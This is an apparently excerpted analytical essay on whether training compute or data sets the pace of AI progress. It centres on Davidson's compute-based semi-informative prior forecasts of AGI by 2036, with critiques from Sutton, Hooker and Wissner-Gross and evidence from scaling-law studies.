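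Brooks also objected that networks need millions of examples to learn what a person can learn from a handful, and that only large companies could afford the biggest training runs. He cited computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. That was much too pessimistic for graphics processors. Nvidia's RTX 5090 of 2025 is about eight times as fast as its RTX 2080 Ti of 2018, a doubling roughly every two years. Brooks was more accurate about energy, as the newer card draws 575 watts and the older one 250. He wanted comparisons between methods to count everything they require, including human ingenuity. A forecaster who agreed would have reason to count researchers as well as compute.

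### Welling and Rogers on data

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He thought Sutton had neglected data, and based this on the bias–variance trade-off, a standard result in statistics. If a model has strong built-in assumptions and they are wrong, no amount of data will correct the resulting errors. A flexible model avoids those errors, but when it has few examples it also fits their accidental features. Flexible models therefore do better when data is plentiful, and human knowledge has to fill the gaps when data is scarce. On this view, cheaper computation helps general methods outperform those built on human knowledge only where there is enough data to learn from.

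Jack Clark (2019), who recommended Welling's piece in his AI newsletter, saw a lasting tension between researchers who bet on compute and those who bet on data. He worried that people who run very large experiments would come to hold different assumptions from everyone else about how much computation matters.

The disagreement sharpened with large language models (LLMs), networks that learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers argues that LLMs may be evidence against Sutton's argument. A game program can generate as much data as it needs, but people had to write the text that LLMs learn from. She thinks scaling has made AI more dependent on human knowledge. Developers also select training text to raise scores on particular tests, which reminds her of the old practice of studying examples and writing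 rules by hand.

Rogers calls this a loophole because Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build into their systems by hand. The distinction is partly justified, since researchers don't have to understand a text to train a network on it. The loophole is narrower in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many answers without human help, much as it can score a game. Elsewhere, a shortage of good text could make additional compute less useful.

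### Hooker on the limits of scaling

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024), who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, asked whether Sutton was right. She answered that scaling had produced persuasive gains but that its link to performance was weakening. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, more and more large models scored below the best small one.

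These comparisons are between model sizes, but a small model can take a lot of compute to train if it trains on enough text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
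| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |

Llama-3 8B used more compute than BLOOM despite being a small fraction of its size. Falcon is a harder case for treating compute as a measure of progress, because it used about five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B, which beat it seven months later. That puts Falcon more than 160 of Davidson's 1% steps ahead of Llama-3 8B.

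In her 2025 lecture *The changing space of optimization*, Hooker gave several reasons why performance doesn't track compute. Better data can replace some compute. For example, training on a well-chosen 30% of a dataset gave better results in one experiment than training on all of it. Networks are also highly redundant. Researchers removed 90% of the weights (the connections between units) from one image network after training, and it lost only about 3% of its performance, mostly on rare examples. Hooker acknowledged that the largest models still led a popular ranking of chatbots. Both can be true, because better methods achieve more with the same compute, and more compute still helps whichever method one uses.

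Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) points to computation at the time a model answers and AI-generated training data as sources of future gains, and both use compute. In her lecture, she reported that choosing among up to five answers from a Cohere model raised the rate at which judges preferred the model by more than 10%. Generating several answers and picking the best is search in Sutton's sense, so it fits the bitter lesson, but a count of training compute doesn't include it.

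### Sutton on large language models

Patel told Sutton that people were using his essay to justify scaling up LLMs. Sutton replied that LLMs use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects LLMs to run short of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asked why an LLM couldn't be the starting point for such a system. Sutton answered that researchers could always have started from human knowledge, but that in practice doing so had always turned out badly because they got locked into it.

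Patel's strongest counterexample was that LLMs trained further with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of known rules by computation but has to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, welcomed Sutton, whom he called "the patron saint of scaling", to his side. They agree about LLMs but disagree about the remedy. Marcus wants to add the symbolic methods that Sutton warns against in his essay, whereas Sutton told Patel that search and learning had "totally won".

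By 2026 Sutton was calling LLMs both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they had allowed enormous scaling but the finite internet would eventually limit them. He told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data was "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His former student Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. The two have a commercial interest in this view, having founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that never stop learning.

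Sutton's later remarks give little support to measuring progress by compute. He told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy. He and Javed also believe that the main obstacle to continual learning is a lack of the right algorithms. Their goal is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, and Javed thinks the right algorithm could already run one on less than 2,000 watts, about what three or four RTX 5090 cards draw. If he is correct, the largest AI companies have had enough compute for a long time, and further increases are little evidence of how close they are to AGI.

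## A forecast that counts growth in training compute as trials

Davidson cites Sutton's essay and an OpenAI paper on scaling laws to support the claim that growth in training compute drives AI progress. Epoch AI points out that Cotra's forecast relies on the same claim. But Davidson starts with a simpler question than Cotra's, asking how fast the record for the largest system has been rising and how fast it will rise.

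### What counts as a trial

A compute trial is a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to train any one AI system, so only record-breaking systems add trials. If one company trains a system with 10^23 FLOP and its rivals then train fifty more with the same amount of compute, those fifty add no trials.

Davidson would have preferred to count all the compute that AI researchers have ever used, including in smaller experiments. That total is hard to measure and forecast, so he uses the compute that trained the largest system as a proxy. In an earlier draft he counted each 1% fall in the price of compute as a trial, but this left out growth in spending. The price fell tenfold about every six years from 1956 to 2020, while spending on the largest systems rose more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018.

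Counting growth in percentages requires a starting amount above zero, because going from no compute to any compute would take infinitely many 1% steps. Davidson starts with what $1 would buy in 1956, about 650,000 FLOP on his figures, and assumes that this was too little to produce AGI. The choice of $1 is arbitrary but makes little difference. He says starting with $100 would raise the forecasts by about two percentage points, though in his central case it raises them by half a point at most.

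### Why the steps are percentages

The percentage steps follow from a toy model of AI research, which Davidson adapts from one the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and C the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. The model is

dA/dt = δ · (dC/dt) · A^φ

where dA/dt is the speed at which the technology improves, dC/dt is the speed at which the compute record rises, and δ is a positive constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one easier. If it is negative, each improvement makes the next one harder, perhaps because researchers have already used up the easy ideas.

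Davidson's version replaces the number of researchers in Jones's model with dC/dt, so compute is its only input.

To find out how technology depends on compute, divide both sides by A^φ and integrate over time, taking A to be zero when C is zero. If φ is below 1, the result is

A = k · C^m, with m = 1/(1 − φ)

where k is another constant. A 1% rise in compute therefore raises A by the same percentage whether the record is a million FLOP or 10^23. With φ = 0.5, for example, m is 2 and each 1% rise in compute raises A by 2.01%.

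Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement in technology (A) has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in compute has a constant chance too, as the trial method requires. The argument also depends on φ being below 1.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes from economic history. If φ were 1, technology in Jones's model would grow at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. During the twentieth century the number of researchers rose exponentially while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant, so φ must be lower. Davidson applies this evidence about researchers to compute without separate support. The value of φ matters a great deal because, with φ = 1, going from 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP would improve AI by the same percentage as all the compute up to 10^23, and almost all the trials in history would come from the last few record-setting systems.

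Davidson admits that the assumption about equal percentage improvements is not trivial either. We could instead give each fixed amount of progress the same chance of producing AGI, which would make each 1% improvement more likely to succeed than the one before. His impression is that impressive breakthroughs don't become more frequent in this way as technology advances. The assumption is hard to test directly because nobody has a scale for measuring A. In practice, the assumption means that each doubling of compute brings the same amount of qualitative progress.

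### An exchange rate between research and compute

Davidson's 1/300 figure comes from reference classes based on years of effort, and he has no similar list of technologies with the compute each one took. He therefore converts the 1/300 into compute, using researcher-years as an intermediate step.

A first-trial probability of 1/300 per year gives even odds of AGI after 299 years. Davidson assumes that research effort grows at the typical rate of 4.3% a year over this period, so total researcher-years double about every 16.5 years, or about 18 times in 299 years.

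To convert research into compute, he assumes that one doubling of total researcher-years has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the compute record. He bases X on an OpenAI study, which found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given image-recognition score 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. If researcher-years grew by 11% a year, their total roughly doubled in that time, so one doubling of research had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute. He uses X = 5 for his central estimate and also tries 1 and 10. The true value may be higher, since research does more for AI than reduce the compute needed for a fixed task.

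A high X lowers the forecast, because each doubling of compute then counts for less. Davidson argues that compute can still drive progress if it grows fast enough, even if a doubling of research is worth five doublings of compute. On his figures, research growing at 11% a year is worth about 0.75 doublings of compute a year. The compute record doubled about 0.9 times a year between 1956 and 2020, so the two inputs would have contributed almost equally.

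A fixed exchange rate also assumes that research and compute can substitute for each other. Davidson has in mind a standard formula from economics, A = R^α · C^β, where R is total researcher-years. X is then α/β, though his footnote inverts the ratio. Under this formula, doubling compute always multiplies A by the same factor, however little research accompanies it. But if progress needs both inputs and one is the bottleneck, more of the other helps very little. Davidson acknowledges that X would then depend on how much of each the field already has, and that no single value would work.

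### The central case in doublings

The formula m/(b + n + m) works in any unit, so we can count doublings, which are easier to follow than thousands of 1% steps. We need b, the number of doublings that would initially have given even odds of AGI; n, the number that had happened by 2020 without producing it; and m, the number still to come by 2036.

For b, the 18 doublings of research are worth about 91 doublings of compute at X = 5:

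299 years × 0.0607 doublings a year × 5 ≈ 91

To calculate n, Davidson compares $1 of compute in 1956 with the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that held the record in 2020. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $4.6 million. Over those 64 years, the amount of compute a dollar buys rose by 11 orders of magnitude, or about 37 doublings. Spending rose from $1 to $4.6 million, which adds 22 doublings and makes n about 59.

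For m, he expects a dollar to buy a hundred times as much compute in 2036 as in 2020, which is between six and seven doublings. The rest depends on spending. If the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, spending adds between four and five doublings and m is about 11. If it costs $100 billion, spending adds about fourteen and m is about 21. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

11/(91 + 59 + 11) = 11/161 ≈ 7%

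21/(91 + 59 + 21) = 21/171 ≈ 12%

Davidson's table gives 7.0% and 13%. A footnote gives 6.9% and 12%, and their average, 9.5%, is his central estimate from this method. The formula also reproduces the other results in his table to within about one percentage point. Each cell below gives the forecast with $100 million of spending, then with $100 billion.

| First-trial probability for a calendar year | X = 1 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
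|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 15%, 25% | 11%, 20% | 8.7%, 15% |
| 1/300 | 13%, 22% | 7.0%, 13% | 4.4%, 8.1% |
| 1/1000 | 8.6%, 15% | 3.0%, 5.5% | 1.6%, 3.1% |

At X = 1, even someone who began with a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gets at least 8.6%, compared with 1.5% when counting calendar years, because the growth in compute outweighs much of the initial doubt. Past failures also limit how high the forecast can go, however optimistic the starting assumption. The upper limit, found by setting b to zero, is 11/70 (about 16%) with the lower spending and 21/80 (about 26%) with the higher.

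The compute forecast is higher than the calendar-year forecast because the compute record rises faster than research effort does in a typical field. At X = 5, a typical year of research counts as about 0.3 doublings of compute, so the 59 doublings before 2020 count as about 193 typical years, and the 11 expected by 2036 as about 37. The compute forecast is higher even though growth slows in the $100 million case, from about 0.9 doublings a year up to 2020 to about 0.7 afterwards.

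Davidson considered $100 million conservative because spending on the largest systems had been rising quickly. AI developers passed that amount within a few years. He thought $100 billion plausible only if earlier systems had shown promising and profitable results. Spending that much would therefore be a sign that AI was going well, but in the formula it only adds trials.

Davidson writes in a footnote that the price of compute has fallen by 13.5 orders of magnitude since 1956, but he puts the figure at 11 in the main text. Using 13.5 adds eight failed doublings and lowers the forecasts by about half a percentage point or less. An error in the projection for 2036 would change the forecasts more, because future doublings appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

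With $100 million of spending, the compute forecast is slightly below the 8% that Davidson gets by counting researcher-years. He suggests that later work could define a trial using both inputs. The formula A = R^α · C^β gives a simple way to do this, because we can convert doublings of research into doublings of compute and add them together. At X = 5, growth in research before 2020 is worth 48 doublings of compute, and growth from 2020 to 2036 is worth another 12. Adding these to the doublings of compute itself gives a forecast of 23/221, or 10%, with the lower spending and 33/231, or 14%, with the higher. Counting both inputs therefore gives a higher forecast than counting either alone.

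### Three quantities from biology

Davidson's other way of setting the first-trial probability uses estimates of how much computation it took to produce human intelligence. Two of these estimates start from Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's performance.

- Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain performs the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP while a child grows into an adult of thirty.
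- Two weeks is about 10^6 seconds, so running a brain for that long takes about 10^21 FLOP.
- Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP.

Davidson attaches a hypothesis to each quantity. AI researchers might have even odds of building AGI by the time they use as much compute as a lifetime of learning, since a child becomes generally intelligent by learning. They might instead have even odds only when they match the compute used by evolution, which produced general intelligence by selection. The two-week figure is a minimum, because the first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find the faults. On this view there was no chance of AGI before the record reached 10^21 FLOP, so earlier failures are uninformative and the count should begin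 there.

Davidson uses these hypotheses as rough guides and doesn't literally believe any of them. He gives evolution's total compute only a 50% chance of being enough, although repeating everything evolution did might seem almost certain to work. He chose 50% partly out of caution and partly because his formula works poorly when success is assumed to be nearly certain by some point.

Davidson combines the hypotheses into two forecasts. The lifetime version starts with $1 in 1956 and reaches even odds of AGI at 10^24 FLOP. GPT-3 was within two doublings of that amount, so b is about 60 and n is 59. These values give a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 8.5% with $100 million of spending and 15% with $100 billion, close to the 8.9% and 16% in his table.

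The evolutionary version starts at 10^21 FLOP and reaches even odds at 10^41. Those 20 orders of magnitude make b about 66. GPT-3 used about 300 times the starting amount, so n is only 8, and the formula gives

11/(66 + 8 + 11) ≈ 13%

21/(66 + 8 + 21) ≈ 22%

These figures match his table. The evolutionary version requires 10^17 times as much compute for even odds as the lifetime version, yet it gives a higher probability of AGI by 2036. This is because its late start removes 50 failed doublings from the count.

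Davidson could have combined the same quantities differently. The table shows the formula's result for each of the four combinations, averaged over the two spending cases.

| Compute that gives even odds | Counting from $1 in 1956 | Counting from 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime of learning, 10^24 FLOP | 12% | 46% |
| Evolution, 10^41 FLOP | 8% | 17% |

Davidson uses the 12% and the 17%. He rejects combining a lifetime's compute with the late start, for which he reports forecasts of 30–50%, because it places half the probability of AGI within only three orders of magnitude. The two assumptions also conflict, because someone who expects AGI after about a lifetime's compute should allow that it might run on much less computing power than a brain, and the late start rules this out. He doesn't discuss combining evolution's compute with a 1956 start, which gives a lower forecast than the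 exchange-rate method.

Davidson departs somewhat from the premise of the isolated forecaster by using these quantities, since that forecaster isn't supposed to know how much computation AGI might require. He includes them because they give broadly similar results to his other method. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because the results depend heavily on which start he pairs with which quantity.

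### Spreading the probability evenly

The trial formula can't sensibly express near-certainty that evolution's compute would be enough, because it always leaves a long tail of probability at very large amounts of compute. Suppose that AGI needs at least 10^20 FLOP and that we are 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40. To leave only 10% beyond 10^40, b has to be just over two orders of magnitude. The formula then gives a 50% chance of AGI before the record reaches 10^23 FLOP, although nothing we assumed makes such early success likely.

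Davidson's alternative is a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between two limits the same probability. He sets the limits at 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP and reserves 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more compute than evolution did. The remaining 80% is spread over 20 orders of magnitude, so each gets 4%.

By 2020, AI developers had covered about 2.7 of those orders of magnitude without producing AGI. Ruling these out raises the probability that AGI arrives within any given remaining one to about 4.5%. In the $100 million case, developers cover another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036, which gives a 15% probability of AGI by then. In the $100 billion case, they cover another 6.3, which gives about 28%.

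In the trial formula, each failed doubling suggests that AGI is harder than we thought, which lowers the estimated chance that the next doubling will succeed. But with a log-uniform distribution, each failed order of magnitude narrows the range of compute that AGI might require, so the next one becomes more likely to succeed. The choice between the two methods depends on how confident we are that 10^41 FLOP would be enough.

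### Where the 15% comes from

Davidson averages the four methods with equal weight, and also gives equal weight to the two spending cases.

| Method | Start of count | $100 million | $100 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate, X = 5 | 1956 | 7.0% | 13% | 10% |
| Lifetime compute | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% | 12% |
| Evolution compute | 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% | 17% |
| Log-uniform | 10^21 FLOP | 15% | 29% | 22% |
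| All four | Mixed | 11% | 20% | 15% |

The exchange-rate method gives 9.5% before rounding. Averaging it with the lifetime method, which adds a biological quantity but keeps the 1956 start, raises the estimate to 11%. Including the two methods that start at 10^21 FLOP raises it to 15%. The biological quantities therefore account for almost six of the 15 percentage points, and more than four of those come from the two methods with a late start.

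Giving the four methods equal weight puts half the weight on a late start, far more than Davidson gives it for calendar years or researcher-years. He does this because he finds the two-week minimum plausible if compute is an important driver of AI progress. That is reasonable, since someone who believes AGI needs a lot of compute should also believe that the machines of 1960 could not have produced it. But the minimum depends on Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, which is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

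A late start also makes the number of virtual successes matter less. Using half a virtual success instead of one gives failures more weight. This cuts the lifetime method's forecast from 12% to 9.2%, because that method counts 59 failed doublings. It cuts the average of all four methods only from 15% to 14%, because the methods with a late start count few failures.

### From three units to one forecast

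Davidson, in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the work, gives these ranges for the chance of AGI by 2036.

| Unit | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-year | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He considered weighting the units unequally. Compute might deserve less weight because counting it is more speculative, but both compute and researcher-years might deserve more because they reflect more information about the effort going into AI. Calendar years would deserve extra weight if the 1/300 figure already allowed for unusually fast growth in those inputs, but he had tried not to build that growth into the figure. The first two considerations seemed to him about equally strong, so he gave each unit a third of the weight.

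Davidson reports 8%, and the average of 4%, 8% and 13% is just over 8%. The 13% is his compute estimate after he lowered it from 15% to allow for the possibility of half a virtual success. With 15%, the average would be 9%.

He also gets about 8% with a more careful method, which adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. He first gives 30% to each unit and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. Half of the compute weight goes to the evolutionary version with its late start, and half to a count from 1956. He then multiplies each weight by the chance that AGI would not be built by 2020, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. For a trial method, that chance is b/(b + n).

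The table shows these steps, using the assumption he makes here that the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $1 billion. The row for compute counted from 1956 uses the exchange-rate method with X = 5.

| View | Initial weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 32% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.0 |
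| Compute from 1956 | 15% | 61% | 12% | 8.8% | 1.0 |
| Compute from 10^21 FLOP | 15% | 89% | 17% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is a little over 7%, close to the 7.5% in Davidson's own table, which he rounds to 8%. The version that counts compute from 1956 loses weight because it implied a 39% chance of AGI by 2020. The evolutionary version gains weight because it includes so few trials before 2020. It starts with 15% of the weight and contributes more than a third of the final forecast, more than any other view in the table.

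The same adjustment takes more weight away from versions of the compute count that assign AGI a higher probability. Davidson started with equal weights on calendar years and on compute with X = 1, which gives a 22% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending reaches $100 billion. By 2020 the weight on compute had fallen from 50% to 23%. When he used the evolutionary version instead, its weight rose to 55%. A forecaster can therefore keep a high estimate after decades without AGI only by assuming that few of those decades count as evidence against it.

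Davidson's overall range for AGI by 2036 is 1% to 18%, and one of the main differences between the two ends is how they treat compute. The low estimate gives compute no weight. The high estimate gives it 40%, assumes $100 billion of spending and relies mostly on late starts. Using the growth he projected in 2021, Davidson also calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

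## The case that datasets set the pace

Davidson's compute trials assume that the other things AI needs will keep up with compute. Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, thought data was usually the last ingredient to arrive. In his 2016 essay for the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he suggested that datasets "might be the key limiting factor" in reaching human-level AI.

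### Six breakthroughs

Wissner-Gross took six advances and asked how old the main algorithm and the main dataset behind each one were at the time.

| Advance | Algorithm | Age in years | Dataset | Age in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles and other texts | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games | 6 |
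| Google translates Arabic and Chinese, 2005 | Statistical translation | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news pages | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts | 20 | 8.6 million documents, including Wikipedia | 1 |
| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | Convolutional network | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over 50 games | 2 |

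On average, the algorithms were 18 years old and the datasets were just under three. Wissner-Gross inferred that the algorithms for a breakthrough are often already in the literature, and that progress comes once someone collects the right data.

All six cases support the claim, but he chose them from "the most publicized AI advances" of the previous thirty years. That selection leaves out datasets that produced no advance, and six cases are too few to show how often new algorithms succeed quickly.

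The way he dates algorithms and datasets also favours his conclusion. He dates each algorithm from the first publication of the idea, although the systems mostly used later variants. He dates Watson's documents from their last update, although Wikipedia began in 2001. GPT-3 shows how much this choice matters. In 2020 its basic design, the transformer, was three years old. Most of its text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that began in 2008, but the pages it used dated from 2016 to 2019. Its data was therefore twelve years old if dated from the start of the archive, or one year old if dated from the newest pages.

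The comparison also leaves out computers. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, and computers became thousands of times faster before the last of the breakthroughs. Each project used fairly recent machines, so a column for hardware age would look much like the one for datasets. Two of the datasets are also doubtful examples. Deep Blue relied more on search than on grandmaster games, and the Arcade Learning Environment is a simulator, in which a program uses compute to produce its own data.

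In a 2016 essay, Wissner-Gross thought existing algorithms and hardware might already be enough to pass standardised exams or write at length, given the right data. Language models could do both by 2023, but they used the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and far more compute than anyone had used in 2016.

### More text for the same programs

Experiments give better evidence than a list of successes, because researchers can vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed. Banko and Brill did this at Microsoft in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), while trying to improve a grammar checker. The task was to choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so they could assemble a billion words of training text, a thousand times more than anyone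 had used for the task.

They trained four simple learning programs on larger and larger portions of it. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in data and was still rising at a billion words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they reported that the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million. A very simple program that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion, so comparisons on small datasets had been a poor guide to which method was better.

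More text also made the programs' mistakes more alike. When one program was wrong, another was right 26% of the time after training on a million words, and 16% of the time after training on a billion. But these results don't support the claim that data makes the choice of method unimportant. Of one program's remaining errors, 57% involved words it had not seen in training, which more text might fix. Another 42% were in cases that were ambiguous from the nearby words alone, and fixing those would take a better method.

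Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made the general case from their experience at Google in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009). They argued that speech recognition and translation had succeeded early because people transcribe and translate for their own purposes and leave behind huge collections of examples. Simple models that memorised short phrases from these collections did better than elaborate models trained on less data. They also thought that many tasks have a threshold amount of data. For example, a program that filled gaps in photographs by copying from other photographs worked poorly with thousands of them and well with millions.

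Their confidence in simple models did not last. In 2016 Google began replacing its memorised phrases with neural networks, which translated better. Large datasets had made translation software useful, but a better method still improved it a great deal.

### ImageNet and 300 million pictures

ImageNet is the best-known case of a dataset that changed a field. Fei-Fei Li began the project at Princeton University in 2007, when Caltech-101, a standard collection of labelled photographs, contained about 9,000 images. Her team took categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and downloaded candidate pictures for each from search engines. They paid tens of thousands of people through Amazon's online labour market to check which pictures matched their category. By 2010 ImageNet had about 14 million pictures in nearly 22,000 categories. The contest that AlexNet won in 2012 used 1.2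 million of them for training.

The contest then used the same training pictures for years, which makes it a useful test of whether data set the pace. The winning error rate fell from about 16% in 2012 to under 4% in 2015. Better networks and more compute must account for most of that fall, because the data hardly changed.

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested what researchers had missed by not enlarging the dataset, using 300 million pictures that Google had labelled automatically, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. Networks first trained on these pictures did better at every task the team tried, and performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pictures. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that a second team found the same pattern with Instagram photographs.

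The gains were modest for so much data. On a standard test of finding objects in pictures, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet to 36.7 with a dataset about 250 times larger, or roughly 0.3 points per doubling. Larger networks gained more, and Sun and colleagues suspected that an earlier study had seen no benefit beyond a certain point because its networks were too small. Their training run took two months on 50 graphics processors and completed only four of the ten or so passes through the data they would have liked.

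### Compute and data in one training budget

These experiments suggest why it is hard to say whether compute or data sets the pace. Processing more data takes more compute, and using a network large enough to benefit from that data takes even more. Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

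Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out the best choice by training over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is for having too little text. If D stays fixed while N grows without limit, the loss falls toward E + B/D^β. Beyond some point, only more text or better use of the same text can improve the model.

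The two exponents were close, so the best model size (N) and the best number of training tokens (D) both grow roughly as the square root of compute. Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should raise model size and training tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

They tested this on DeepMind's model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens:

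6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, including a broad exam-style test on which it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. This improvement would add almost nothing to Davidson's count of trials, because it came from dividing the same compute differently.

If the compute budget rises a hundredfold, to 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP, the best model has ten times as many parameters and is trained on ten times as much text, or 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. If only 1.4 trillion tokens exist, the developer must either train a model of 7 trillion parameters on them or train a smaller model on the same text repeatedly. Either choice wastes some of the compute. Compute can therefore be the limit at one budget and data at another.

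The 20-to-1 ratio is only a rule of thumb. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that the optimal number of tokens per parameter is lower for better text. Developers also train small models on much more text than the ratio implies, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama-3 8B used nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

### Did cheap computing create the datasets?

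A defender of compute can reply that large datasets are a product of cheap computing. ImageNet needed digital cameras, search engines and an online labour market. Hardly any of its pictures would have been available to a researcher in 1980, who could not have used them anyway. Even in 2001, one of the programs in Banko and Brill's companion paper could not run on more than 100 million words.

But cheap computing did not make researchers collect more data. Banko and Brill reported that the average training set at one workshop on very large text collections barely grew between 1995 and 2000, while the text available online grew enormously. They thought that with good tools, labeling another 100 million words by part of speech might cost $200,000. The largest standard image dataset likewise stayed the same size for five years after 2012 while graphics processors improved. Wissner-Gross blamed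 incentives, since researchers win more funding and attention for algorithms than for datasets.

In early face detection, data mattered much more than compute. Around 2001, three programs learned to find faces in photographs about equally well, using little computing power. *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, reports that the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros credits the advance to the realisation that programs also need examples of pictures without faces.

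The defender's reply also implies that the price of computing would be a better measure than the compute used in the largest training run, if cheap computing helps AI mainly by producing data. The computing that made ImageNet possible was spread across millions of cameras, home computers and servers. Davidson counts the compute used to train the largest single system, and that amount did not affect how many photographs people put online.

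### The supply of human text

Text became scarcer relative to compute in the 2020s. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate that each year web text grows by 3% while the compute developers use to train on it quadruples.

A later revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be four times larger or smaller. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times. After adjusting for both, the paper put the usable supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so at that rate one would reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Training a model efficiently on the whole supply would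 take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

That limit is far enough away to make little difference to Davidson's forecast. It is about 17 doublings of compute beyond GPT-3, and he expected between 11 and 21 by 2036. If compute beyond the limit did not help at all, his exchange-rate estimate with $100 billion of spending would fall from 12% to 10%.

Extra compute can also replace some text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that up to four passes over the same text are almost as good as new text, after which the benefit falls quickly. Kim and colleagues looked for better ways to use unlimited compute on a fixed 200 million tokens. Standard models got worse after too many passes because they fitted accidental features of the text. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this, and averaging the predictions of several models helped further. Kim and colleagues estimated that the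 standard method would need about five times as much text to match these results, however much compute it used. Even with the new methods, the loss approached a floor that only more text or another new method could lower. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) adds that, in practice, the best settings can require too many sequential training steps to finish on time.

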